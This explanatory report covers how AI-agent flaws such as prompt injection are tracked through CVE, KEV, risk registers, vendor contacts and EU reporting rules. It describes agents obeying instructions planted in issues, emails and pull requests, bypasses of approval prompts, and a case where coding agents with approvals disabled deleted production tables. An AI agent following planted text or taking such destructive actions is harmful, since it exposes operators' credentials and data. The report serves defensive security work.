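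The strain also affects bug bounties, the rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, closed its bounty in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming the team, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

Forum participants complained about reports that showed no security impact or ignored what a product was designed to trust. A maintainer could make the same complaint about a report that shows only an agent obeying planted text. Researchers who have found a broken approval step now have to convince readers who have seen many of these weak reports. If the attack does not work every time, their findings also take longer to check.

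Daniel Larson of CISA described a further delay at the CNAs of last resort, which depend on suppliers to confirm technical details. A supplier may be too busy to answer in time, and it may be unclear which supplier to ask when the flaw is in a dependency or an abandoned project. Agents built from several suppliers' parts add to this difficulty.

Several speakers argued against treating the growth as a crisis. In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Gamblin said CVE exists to name flaws, and a longer list partly reflects more organisations finding and reporting flaws. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence argued that disclosures are growing much faster than attackers' use of them.

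Few of the flaws disclosed in 2026 are known to have been exploited. CISA confirmed attacks on 283 flaws in 2026 up to early November, compared with 245 in all of 2025, NDTV reports. Of the roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026 by then, only about 200 were in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Google's researchers saw attacks on 0.23% of the year's flaws, and VulnCheck, which keeps a broader catalogue, puts the share at about 1.4%. But attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

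Gamblin and Hansen are right about the catalogue as a whole, but their argument is less reassuring for agent flaws. They assume that a security team can pick out the few records that matter by using evidence of attacks and data about affected products, but both are often missing for agents.

Severity scores are also a poor guide when attackers can combine flaws. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys told the forum that CVE data should show how this can be done. For example, attackers can combine the flaws in OpenClaw's gateway, none of which the project rated critical.

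### A pilot for companies that find flaws with AI

AI companies can now find flaws in other people's software faster than the usual procedures for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can handle them. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let these companies assign CVE IDs to flaws they discover, under stricter conditions than those for ordinary CNAs.

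A participating company must have a person validate its findings and must provide reproducible evidence. Its records must give the weakness type and the most usable information it has about affected versions. It must notify the supplier before publishing and, where feasible, propose a fix, unless the supplier has said it doesn't want one. The company must also judge whether a flaw is likely to matter in real installations.

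If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company cannot assign the ID. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must try to work with that one. Other suppliers may choose any CNA, but after 72 hours without an assignment the AI company can assign the ID and publish the record itself. That is very little time for a volunteer maintainer to reproduce a flaw, let alone fix it. The pilot also requires companies to minimise the time users are exposed without a fix, so a careful participant would often wait longer before publishing.

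The pilot runs for six months. The CVE Program will then review the pilot's results, risks, workload and value to people who use the records, and may extend, change or end it. The terms don't list any participants. In April, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said AI companies "should be better represented" in the Program, and Johannes Kaspar Clos of the EU's cybersecurity agency mentioned Anthropic as a potential CNA.

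The pilot does not address prompt injection as a class. An AI company could use the pilot to record a broken permission check in someone else's agent. But the ordinary CNA rules and policies such as OpenAI's still determine whether the company's own assistant has a vulnerability when it follows instructions in a planted email. The pilot might also exclude some agent flaws, because it forbids assigning a CVE ID when untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an unsupported installation. A developer could therefore avoid a CVE record by documenting a risky but common setup as unsupported.

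### The Cloud Security Alliance's narrow scope

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry organisation, has also become a CNA. Its AI security arm, the CSAI Foundation, announced this along with other measures for AI agents. TechInformed quotes the Alliance's initial scope as "addressing vulnerabilities in our software tools", so the Alliance cannot assign a CVE ID to a flaw in Claude Code, Copilot or OpenClaw, and researchers still have no dedicated authority for agent flaws.

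The Alliance calls the scope initial, so it may widen later. For now, another of the measures is more relevant to prompt injection. The foundation has taken over the Autonomous Action Runtime Management specification, which describes how a system should check an agent's action against a policy before the action runs and record the decision.

### Prompt injection in real attacks

Most of the injections described so far were researchers' tests. To see what other people were attempting, Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers first searched for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Many of the matches were articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was suspicious in context, and the researchers checked the results by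 hand.

The real injections were mostly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or efforts to keep AI agents away from a site. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and many seemed to be experiments by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

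Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It reports only this relative change, so the increase could represent few pages. Google also looked only for known phrases on public pages and left out most social media. The attacks on Copilot arrived by email, and those on coding agents came through GitHub issues and pull requests. An attacker with a specific victim has little reason to place an injection on an ordinary web page, so the study is better evidence about casual attempts than about targeted ones.

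CISA's KEV catalogue would be the clearest place to find a confirmed attack. Expel lists 11 AI-related CVEs that CISA had added by 19 August 2026: six in Langflow, two in LiteLLM, and one each in Trivy, Ray and MLflow. Expel describes the first nine, which include missing login checks, SQL injection and malicious code in a software package. It does not describe any of the nine as prompt injection. Expel also reports exploit evidence for 4.2% of the AI flaws it assessed, but that figure includes public demonstrations and predicted risk as well as attacks.

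Attacks on flaws with these labels can still involve prompt injection. Google's threat researchers say attackers use either prompt injection or crafted workflow files to reach the parts of Langflow and Flowise that run code. CISA would still list the flaw under whatever fault allowed the code to run.

KEV is also unlikely to list many prompt injection flaws, even if attackers use them, because it requires a CVE ID and evidence of exploitation. Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review has no CVE ID, and attacks like EchoLeak leave little evidence. A KEV listing is one of the three ways to get priority in the NVD, so a flaw that isn't listed is also less likely to get the product data that scanners need. A customer who wants that data for an agent flaw may have to request it from NIST by email.

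## Risk registers for flaws that stay open

A company whose coding agent has a flaw without a CVE ID, or with a record its scanner cannot match, still needs somewhere to track the flaw. CISA guidance for US federal agencies, updated on 25 August 2026 and quoted in disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), states that the CVE Program "is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and that agencies should fix certain flaws that do not qualify for an ID. CISA's examples include unusual configurations of a web service and exploitable configurations of login systems. An agent with too many permissions is a similar problem, because the fault may lie in how one customer set it up.

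In a June directive, CISA (2026) told agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. People will forget a deferred flaw unless it has an owner and a review date. Organisations usually record these decisions in a risk register, which lists each open risk with its owner, controls, decision and review date.

A security team removes a flaw from its vulnerability list once it has installed the fixed version. An entry in a risk register starts with something the organisation depends on and what could go wrong with it. If the organisation depends on an agent that reads text from strangers, that dependency remains after every patch, so the entry can stay open even when a vulnerability scanner finds nothing.

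### What goes into an entry

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is NIST's main guidance on supplier risk. It treats supplier risk as part of ordinary risk management at every level of an organisation, and includes risk assessments for individual products and services. For an agent, that means assessing the suppliers of the model, the runtime and any connected tools together.

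NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) provides a risk register template with 12 fields, including a description of the risk, its likelihood and impact, the chosen response and its cost, an owner, and a status. A longer "risk detail record" can hold the assumptions behind the estimates, supplier contracts, and the dates of the last and next assessments.

The risk description in a register entry should be a scenario. NIST's example of a bad description is "I'm worried about floods", which is too vague to analyse. A better one describes a hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre, damages critical servers and costs the business revenue. "Prompt injection" is as vague as "floods", so a usable entry states who plants the text, where the agent reads it, what the agent can then do and what the company would lose.

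NIST defines a vulnerability more broadly than the CVE Program does, as any condition that enables a harmful event. Its examples include a configuration error and a person open to malicious persuasion. A company therefore doesn't need to settle whether a flaw deserves a CVE ID before recording the risk that its agent will follow planted instructions.

The template allows a company to respond to the risk from its agent in four ways: accept it, transfer part of the loss by buying insurance, mitigate it by installing a patch or reducing the agent's permissions, or avoid it by stopping the agent from reading public text. After any response, the owner estimates the remaining risk, called the residual risk. If it is still too high, the owner has to find further controls or consider giving up the activity. Installing a patch therefore leads to a new estimate and does not by itself close the entry.

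### A record for an agent's standing permissions

NIST's template is general enough for any risk, so it gives little guidance on what to record about an agent. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) proposes a more specific record for what it calls an agentic posture vulnerability (APV). "Posture" is the security industry's term for how an organisation arranges its permissions and controls. An APV comes from the combination of an agent's settings, tools, credentials and network access, and can exist even when every component works as documented.

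In their example, three developers on one team had turned off their agents' approval prompts for individual commands because the prompts slowed them down. The developers' machines also held credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The developers had recently created these tables as temporary workspace and meant to rebuild them. Reviewers found that the deletions were authorised and that the company had lost no production data.

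The company had no incident to respond to, but nothing in its setup would have stopped an agent from deleting a table of customer records. No attacker took part, but one could have exploited the same permissions with planted text. Salomon and colleagues argue that teams miss this problem when they handle each alert separately. A team reviews a command, closes the alert and later gets a different one caused by the same permissions. A rule against deleting tables would not stop an agent from copying a credential.

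Under their definition, an APV exists when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The combination of permissions and controls lasts beyond a single event.
2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the organisation approves or routinely expects.
3. The agent can cause a consequential effect.
4. That effect exceeds what the task authorises, or lacks a required check beforehand, or would leave too little evidence for anyone to govern the agent's authority.

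The database case meets all four conditions. The settings persisted, debugging was routine, deleting a production table is consequential, and no independent check came before it. The conditions also exclude trivial problems. Poor logging does not count if the agent can do no serious harm, and neither does an effect that a reliable control already blocks. If nobody can tell whether a task authorised an effect, the organisation should review it without assuming a violation.

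A project that let Claude Code Security Review read strangers' pull requests while the tool had access to secrets would probably have an APV, even after Anthropic's fix, which blocked only one command. Salomon and colleagues still want CVE IDs and patches for broken checks in a product.

The minimum record has eight fields:

- an identifier and the type of gap
- the affected systems and how long the exposure has lasted
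- what the agent's tasks authorise
- what the agent can actually do, and which control is missing
- the evidence
- the owner and the decision
- the required change
- proof that the change worked

NIST's template has no separate fields for what an agent should do and what it can do, the details that matter most here. The APV record has no estimate of likelihood or financial loss, so a company that has to compare the agent with its other risks needs parts of both.

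The lifecycle has five steps. The security team first confirms that the agent can cause the harmful effect, then identifies every affected agent and credential and assigns an owner. The owner decides whether to fix, reduce or accept the risk. Someone changes the permissions or controls, and the team tests the result. In the database case, the proposal was to make access to production read-only by default, grant temporary extra access when a task needs it, and require separate authorisation before an agent changes a production database's structure.

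A month without deleted tables would not be enough to close that record, because the agents might have had other work. The team would have to test all three developers' setups and confirm that the database refuses the deletion or requires separate approval. However, Salomon and colleagues also let a team close a record by formally accepting the risk. That is too generous, because accepting the risk does not reduce the damage the agent can do. NIST's approach of continuing to monitor accepted risks is safer.

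The proposal is a position paper with one anonymised case, whose records are confidential. All three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents and could benefit if customers adopt a new kind of record. They suggest comparing APV records with ordinary alert handling to see which leads to more verified fixes and fewer repeat problems, but report no such test. They also acknowledge that the underlying risks, such as excessive permissions, are familiar. The four conditions are still a useful checklist for organisations that don't adopt the term.

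### A sample entry

The following entry combines the two formats for an invented software company. Its coding agent reads issues that anyone can post on the company's public repositories, tries to reproduce the reported bugs, and posts the results. The agent's vendor has patched one reported injection. All the figures are assumptions.

| Field | Entry on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | AG-014. Open, with the remaining risk accepted until 5 March 2027 |
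| Dependency | Coding agent, the vendor's current model, the GitHub integration and one MCP server |
| Scenario | A stranger posts an issue containing instructions. The agent follows them and reveals a cloud credential, which the stranger uses to copy customer data |
| Scope and exposure | Six public repositories, since 3 June 2026 |
| Authorised work | Reproduce bugs in a cloud test account and post a comment |
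| Actual authority | Shell commands without approval. The old credential did not expire and could read customer data. The new one lasts 15 minutes and reaches only the test account |
| Linked records | Vendor advisory for the patched injection, no CVE ID |
| Likelihood | 200 hostile issues a year. Each had a 0.5% chance of success before the patch and has 0.1% after it |
| Impact | $400,000 with the old credential, $20,000 with the new one |
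| Response | Mitigate with the patch and the new credentials, which cost $30,000 a year to run. Accept the rest |
| Owners | Head of platform engineering for the controls, head of security for the accepted risk |
| Evidence | 300 test injections with no success. The new credential failed to open customer data |
| Next retest | 8 January 2027, then monthly |
| Next vendor contact | 12 January 2027 |
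| Reopen early if | The model, tools, repositories or credentials change, a test injection succeeds, or someone reports a new attack |
| At expiry | The agent loses access to public issues unless the head of security renews the decision |
| Close when | The agent no longer reads public issues, or tests in all six repositories show that it cannot reach any credential |

The formula for repeated attempts gives the yearly chance of at least one success before the patch:

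$$1-(1-0.005)^{200} \approx 63\%$$

NIST calculates exposure by multiplying an event's probability by the total loss if it occurs. Here that gives 63% of $400,000, or $252,000. This is an average over many imagined years, not the amount the company would lose in any one of them.

The patch lowers the yearly chance of at least one successful attack to 18% and the expected loss to $72,000. Each attack becomes five times less likely to succeed, but the yearly chance falls by a factor of only 3.5. This is because many years at the old rate would contain several successes, and the formula counts such a year once.

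The new credentials then reduce the expected loss from $72,000 to $3,600. Without the patch, they would have reduced it from $252,000 to $12,600, which is a larger reduction than the patch achieves alone. A vulnerability scanner that checks only version numbers would detect the patch but not the new credentials.

### How the result moves with the guesses

The company does not really know any of the three inputs. Most repositories have no count of hostile issues, the success rate depends on attacks nobody has written yet, and the loss depends on what the attacker does with the credential. The next table starts from the entry's final position and changes one assumption at a time.

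| Assumption changed | Yearly chance of a success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | $3,600 |
| 20 hostile issues a year | 2% | $400 |
| 2,000 hostile issues a year | 86% | $17,200 |
| 1% success for each issue | 87% | $17,400 |
| $400,000 loss despite the new credentials | 18% | $72,000 |

By the earlier calculation for failed attacks, the company's 300 test injections show only that a success rate above 1% is unlikely. To support the 0.1% in the entry, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a success.

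The size of the loss is the most important guess. The yearly chance can't exceed 100%, so if the company loses $20,000 at most once a year, more attacks can't raise the expected loss above $20,000. But if the new credentials fail to contain the damage, the expected loss returns to $72,000. That the credentials will contain it is also the easiest assumption to test, because the company can try one and see whether the cloud service rejects it.

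Limiting what the credential can reach matters more than making it expire after 15 minutes. An attacker with permission to change a program's code, as Pillar Security's researchers had for Gemini CLI, could within minutes do damage that would remain after the credential expired.

The formula counts at most one loss a year, as if the company would notice the first theft and stop the rest. If thefts went unnoticed, the company could expect one successful attack a year on average before the patch, and the expected loss would be $400,000 instead of $252,000. The formula also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the agent instead obeyed either every attack or none, the yearly chance of a theft would stay at 0.1% and the final expected loss would be $20.

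The $3,600 estimate is too uncertain to be a forecast, with a range from $20 to $72,000, but it can still help with a decision. The new credentials cost $30,000 a year and, on the entry's assumptions, save $68,400. If the other inputs are right, the credentials pay for themselves as long as a theft with the old credential would cost more than about $187,000. Managers can discuss whether that is likely without agreeing on an exact loss.

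NIST prefers numerical estimates where the data allow them, but notes that their quality depends on the inputs. It also suggests showing the chance of losses above different amounts. For the sample company, an 18% chance of losing $20,000 is more informative than an average loss of $3,600. The loss should include secondary costs, such as lost customers, which are easy to omit.

### Accepted risks that nobody looks at again

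A risk register can become a way to put off dealing with risks. Accepting a risk has no immediate consequences for a manager, while taking a tool away from developers causes complaints right away. The entry then makes the problem look managed, and the person who accepted the risk may have left by the time something goes wrong.

An expiry date helps only if something happens when it passes. In the sample entry, the agent loses access to public issues unless the head of security renews the decision, so doing nothing leads to the safer result. The company could also require a new test before each renewal. Otherwise the head of security might renew the decision every three months based on the same 300 injections.

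Review dates alone are too slow for agents because a vendor can change the model or runtime on any day, so the entry also reopens when the model, tools or credentials change. NIST similarly distinguishes audits, which find a breach afterwards, from indicators that warn of one in advance. For this company, useful indicators would be the number of tool calls the runtime refuses and the number of credentials the agent can reach.

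The company also needs to watch what data leaves its systems. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerability work at CISA, called this a basic ability for anyone running critical systems. In the same October 2026 talk, Gazlay said that teams can safely ignore most vulnerabilities and that he needs proof of a flaw's impact before telling anyone to act. This advice is reasonable for a catalogue that is growing so quickly, but it works less well for attacks like EchoLeak, which leave victims with little evidence. A register lets a company keep such a risk under review without treating it as an emergency.

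However, a low estimate can lead a company to remove an entry from the register. NIST allows organisations to leave out risks below a chosen level of exposure, and a company might well set that level above $3,600. The company would then drop the sample entry because of controls that nobody would be checking any more. Applying the threshold to the $252,000 exposure from before the patch and the new credentials would be safer.

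Expiry dates and retests help only the organisation that keeps the register. Hundreds of companies could record the same weakness in the same agent without learning from each other, and the vendor might never hear about it. Sharing whole entries is unrealistic, because attackers could use them against the companies that wrote them. Salomon and colleagues could not release the records behind their own case. But a company could send the vendor or a CNA just the parts about the product, such as the kind of text that carried the instructions and the check that failed.

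### Catalogues proposed beside CVE

Several projects keep shared lists of AI flaws that fit poorly in CVE. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has the longest. AVID added 277 reports in its 2026 relaunch, but many restate flaws that already had CVE IDs, including flaws in OpenClaw. An OpenClaw owner who finds one of these reports gets a second ID for the same flaw. AVID has paused new vulnerability records and accepts only reports.

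AVID is more useful for test results. One of its four report types, the measurement, contains a numerical result and the data behind it. If a tester found that an injection worked on one model 4% of the time, that rate could go in a measurement, while a CVE Record has no standard place for it. A company could then replace the guessed success rate in its register with the measured one, provided the test used the same model and runtime.

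Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) comes from Bawbel, a company that makes a scanner for agent components. In *Why we built AVE*, Chak explains that researchers were using different names for the same attacks, and that AVE is meant to complement CVE. Each AVE record describes a class of attack, such as hiding instructions in a tool's description, so it is closer to a CWE entry than to a CVE Record. It does not identify which version of which product a customer should replace.

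AVE shows little sign of use outside Bawbel. In late May 2026, the AVE repository had 48 records and a history of 15 changes. Anyone who proposes a new record must also write a detection rule for Bawbel's scanner. The identifiers may be useful labels within that scanner, but customers cannot expect vendors' advisories to mention them.

AVE scores its records with AIVSS, a method from OWASP that adjusts CVSS scores for agents:

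$$\text{AIVSS} = \frac{\text{CVSS} + \text{AARS}}{2} \times \text{ThM} \times \text{mitigation factor}$$

AARS is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, such as whether the agent acts without approval or keeps a memory between sessions. ThM depends on how far attackers have got with the attack. In Chak's example, an injection might score 4.0 in a chatbot without tools and 8.5 in an agent with tools and memory. CVSS base scores do not have separate factors for these features, so scoring them separately is sensible.

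The scores are less precise than they look. AVE's instructions set ThM at 0.75 by default, 0.9 for attacks in active use and 1.0 for "weaponised" ones. Unless the mitigation factor can exceed 1, no flaw can score above 7.5 at the default setting. If Anthropic's rating of 9.4 for Guan's finding were used as the CVSS score, the finding could score at most 7.3 until someone had used the attack. AVE's template also contains a mistake. Its CVSS score of 8.5, AARS of 7.5 and ThM of 0.75 give 6.0 (medium), but it lists the result as 8.0 (high). *Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records*, an earlier version of the page, used a ThM of 1.0, so someone seems to have changed the input without recalculating the score.

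Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for putting new AI standards into the CVE Program because organisations already use its infrastructure. The limited reach of AVID and AVE supports this argument. Palo Alto Networks wants the Program to cover backdoored models and poisoned datasets, which it says are currently out of scope. The wider scope would still not cover the permissions an individual customer chooses.

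The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for another way to share information, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) through which companies would exchange warnings about threats. In February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo was still going through government departments and that the centre had no launch date. It does not appear to have opened since. A separate organisation has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025, when it announced itself in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

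IT-ISAC, the IT industry's existing centre, would rather not have a new one, as the title of its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes clear. Whether they used a new centre or the existing ones, companies would fear legal trouble if they discussed their weaknesses. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the government's new council for critical infrastructure lacks the liability protections of its predecessor. A company would have particular reason to keep quiet about an open register entry, since the entry describes a risk the company knew about and chose to accept.

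Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that is already running, helps CISA check and deduplicate reports of flaws found by AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Gazlay said it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. A researcher could use Gold Eagle to report a broken permission check in an agent, but it is not designed for a company whose agent merely has too much access.

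For those cases, the most practical step so far may be to agree on what to record. More than 400 participants discussed how to handle incidents involving AI at a NIST workshop in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, their recommendations included common formats for documenting incidents, and the resulting report emphasises detailed records of an organisation's agents, their identities and the outside products they depend on. A company that already keeps entries like AG-014 would have most of those records.

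## Vendor security contacts and how often to use them

A CVE feed contains only the flaws that a CNA has decided to record, and other changes can also affect the company's estimates. A vendor security contact is a person or team the customer can ask about those changes. Entry AG-014 therefore includes a date for the next contact with the agent's vendor.

### News that a CVE feed leaves out

Some fixes arrive without an announcement. Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's shell access after Meged's first finding but published no fixed version, so a customer would have had to ask Anthropic about the fix. Some open-source maintainers have also shipped fixes without an advisory for flaws that Anthropic's models found. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 such flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches.

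Defaults can become stricter or looser. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainers describe having to choose between tight workspace limits, which users complained about, and loose ones, which could lead to security incidents. A vendor can also replace a hosted model, and the customer can then learn little about its current agent from earlier injection tests.

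Vendors also know about limits they have not yet fixed. In its bug bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was working on a broader fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt for commands, and that it expected to close new reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. A customer who relied on the prompt would want to know this, and might never see an advisory for each bypass. In the same rules, Anthropic warned that when Claude Code accepts edits automatically, it can change any file in its working folder, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility.

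The same rules offer $100 for reports that lead Anthropic to document a risk, the amount it paid Guan. All of this is public, but on a page for bug hunters, where a customer's security team may not think to look.

### What the vendors publish

| Vendor | Reporting channel | Reply time | Advisories and CVE IDs | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | HackerOne form, with separate addresses for model safety | Acknowledgement within 3 business days | Advisories for some Claude Code flaws | Not in its disclosure policy |
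| OpenAI | Security reports, plus a safety bug bounty | Aims to acknowledge within 3 business days | Generally no IDs for server-side flaws | Public list of CVEs on its Trust Portal |
| Google | Bug bounties, with product reports paused in the open-source programme | Not checked | GitHub advisory for Gemini CLI | Not checked |
| Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked | CVE Records for critical cloud flaws, even if customers need not act | Not checked |
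| OpenClaw | Private report on GitHub, or email | No fixed time | GitHub advisories, with CVE IDs for some flaws | Advisories and release notes |

The pause at Google, which SecurityWeek reported, is temporary. Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July, with authority over the software and services it develops, maintains or distributes. Anthropic therefore normally decides first whether a flaw in Claude Code receives a CVE ID.

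OpenAI's safety bug bounty covers problems that may not count as ordinary vulnerabilities. SecurityBrief reports that these include prompt injection by a third party, so a researcher can submit an attack on ChatGPT even if OpenAI would not give it a CVE ID. OpenAI's teams may move a report between the safety and security programmes.

OpenClaw's maintainers sort flaws into four severity levels. According to OpenClaw's *Incident response*, they prepare fixes for critical and high-severity flaws as fast as is practical and leave the rest for normal releases. They may mention low-risk improvements only in the release notes, so an owner who follows CVE Records alone could miss them.

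### Promises to researchers and promises to customers

The three-day targets apply to people who report a vulnerability, so they don't cover a customer who asks whether last week's update changed a default. An acknowledgement confirms only that the report arrived. OpenAI promises further updates when there is something noteworthy to share, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises "best efforts" to keep researchers informed. Neither company sets a number of days for a fix.

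Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets targets for publishing details of flaws the company finds in other people's software. It aims to publish after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, though it may publish earlier or later in some cases. A customer could reasonably ask for similar targets for Claude Code.

Vendors' confidentiality terms with researchers can delay warnings to customers. OpenAI keeps a report confidential while it works on a fix, and Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written notice before they tell anyone else. This secrecy is reasonable because the details could help attackers, but a vendor could still tell customers to turn off a tool temporarily without explaining the attack.

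Customers' rights depend mainly on their contracts, which may set a deadline for notifying them of a breach. A company should check whether that deadline also applies to a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited.

A customer whose own test injection succeeds can report it through the channel that security researchers use. Anthropic's policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, so the report should show what the runtime did, such as running a command without approval. The customer should also ask when it may warn its own clients, because it would otherwise be bound by the policy's confidentiality terms.

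### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Manufacturers also have duties that do not depend on a contract. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

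Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
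| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available | Within a month |

The manufacturer files each report through a single EU platform. The report goes to the national security response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team passes it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available, but may delay this in exceptional cases.

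Manufacturers must also inform affected users, which the online guide *Article 14* describes as a separate duty. The deadlines on the Commission's page are for reports to authorities, so a customer who wants a fixed deadline for being notified should still put one in its contract.

Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it in a system without the owner's permission. Guan's and Meged's tests would not meet this definition. Neither would EchoLeak, since nobody has reported a real theft. The reporting duty therefore adds little warning about flaws that researchers find before attackers do.

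The definition does not require a CVE ID. A vendor might still argue, as vendors do under the CVE rules, that an agent following planted text is not a vulnerability. Even if the vendor won that argument, a theft through an injected email might require a report, since severe incidents, as TechTarget describes them, include events that compromise sensitive data.

The deadlines depend on when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 treats this as the point when an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A manufacturer can learn of the problem from a customer's complaint, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out. A customer who finds evidence of an attack should therefore send it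 in writing and keep a dated copy. When the EU platform opened, it did not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the customer's copy could matter in a later dispute.

Addleshaw Goddard also notes that the reporting duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. If the regulation covers Gemini CLI, which Google has retired, Google would still have to report attacks on it.

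#### Hosted agents and open-source runtimes

The regulation covers a service on the manufacturer's own servers if a product needs that service to perform one of its functions. One example in the European Union's text is a mobile app that depends on the manufacturer's database. By the same reasoning, the regulation probably covers Claude Code and Codex together with the hosted models their makers provide, as well as the servers behind a ChatGPT phone app.

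The regulation probably doesn't cover an assistant that people use only through a website. It leaves ordinary cloud services to a different EU law, Directive 2022/2555, and excludes services that someone other than the manufacturer is responsible for. So if an OpenClaw owner connects the program to another company's model, that model would not count as part of OpenClaw.

The regulation covers open-source software when someone supplies it commercially, which can include giving it away as a platform for selling other services. It does not cover software that its makers do not monetise, and people who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under it.

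Lighter rules apply to "stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. According to TechTarget, stewards must also report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. OpenClaw has a foundation with employees, and companies run the program in production, so the foundation may well qualify as a steward. A company that sells its own product built on OpenClaw would probably have a manufacturer's full duties.

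### How long news takes to reach a customer

Suppose a customer learns about flaws or changes only at meetings held every $T$ days, and they appear at random times. The delay ranges from almost zero, for those that appear just before a meeting, to almost $T$ days, for those that appear just after one. The average delay is $T/2$, so meetings every 30 days mean an average delay of 15 days and a maximum of 30.

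A contract can also require the vendor to give notice within $c$ days. If the vendor always waits until the deadline unless a meeting comes first, the average delay is

$$c-\frac{c^2}{2T}$$

With a 72-hour clause and monthly meetings, this gives $3 - 9/60$, or 2.85 days.

| Arrangement | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting every 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| Meeting every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days |
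| Meeting every 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| Every 30 days, with 72-hour notice of all relevant news | 2.85 days | 3 days |
| Every 90 days, with 72-hour notice of all relevant news | 2.95 days | 3 days |
| Every 30 days, with 72-hour notice of half the relevant news | 8.9 days | 30 days |

Extra meetings hardly reduce the delay once a clause covers everything the customer needs to know. But a clause that mentions only "vulnerabilities" may leave out changed defaults, new models and flaws the vendor does not accept as vulnerabilities. Adding these to the clause would help more than meeting every week.

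At AG-014's assumed rate of 200 hostile issues a year, about eight would arrive in 15 days and fewer than two in three days.

The calculation starts when the vendor has something it is willing to share. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and monthly meetings would not have shortened that. News also doesn't always arrive at random times. Microsoft publishes many fixes on a fixed day each month, so a customer can schedule a meeting soon afterwards. According to SANS, the July 2026 release addressed 622 vulnerabilities, so the customer should ask about the products it uses rather than what is new.

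### A proposed schedule

Nobody appears to have tested how often customers should contact an agent's vendor. The schedule proposed below is based on the delay calculation and the cases above, and its intervals are judgements.

| Occasion | When to make contact | Questions for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Routine review | Monthly, or quarterly with a broad notice clause | What have you fixed without an advisory? Which defaults, permissions or pre-approved lists have changed? Which known limits remain? |
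| New model or major runtime version | Before the change if possible, otherwise within three days | How did this exact combination perform against repeated attacks? Can we keep the old version while we test? |
| Public report of an attack on the product | Same day | Were we exposed, and between which dates? What content carried the instructions, and how could data leave? |
| Successful test injection by the customer | Same day, through the researchers' channel | Can you reproduce it? Which limit should have stopped it? Will you assign a CVE ID? |
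| Suspected real attack | Immediately, through an emergency contact | Which logs can you preserve? Which credentials should we revoke? Have you notified the authorities? |
| Contract renewal | Two or three months before | Which limits do you treat as security boundaries? What must you tell us within 72 hours? When does support end? |

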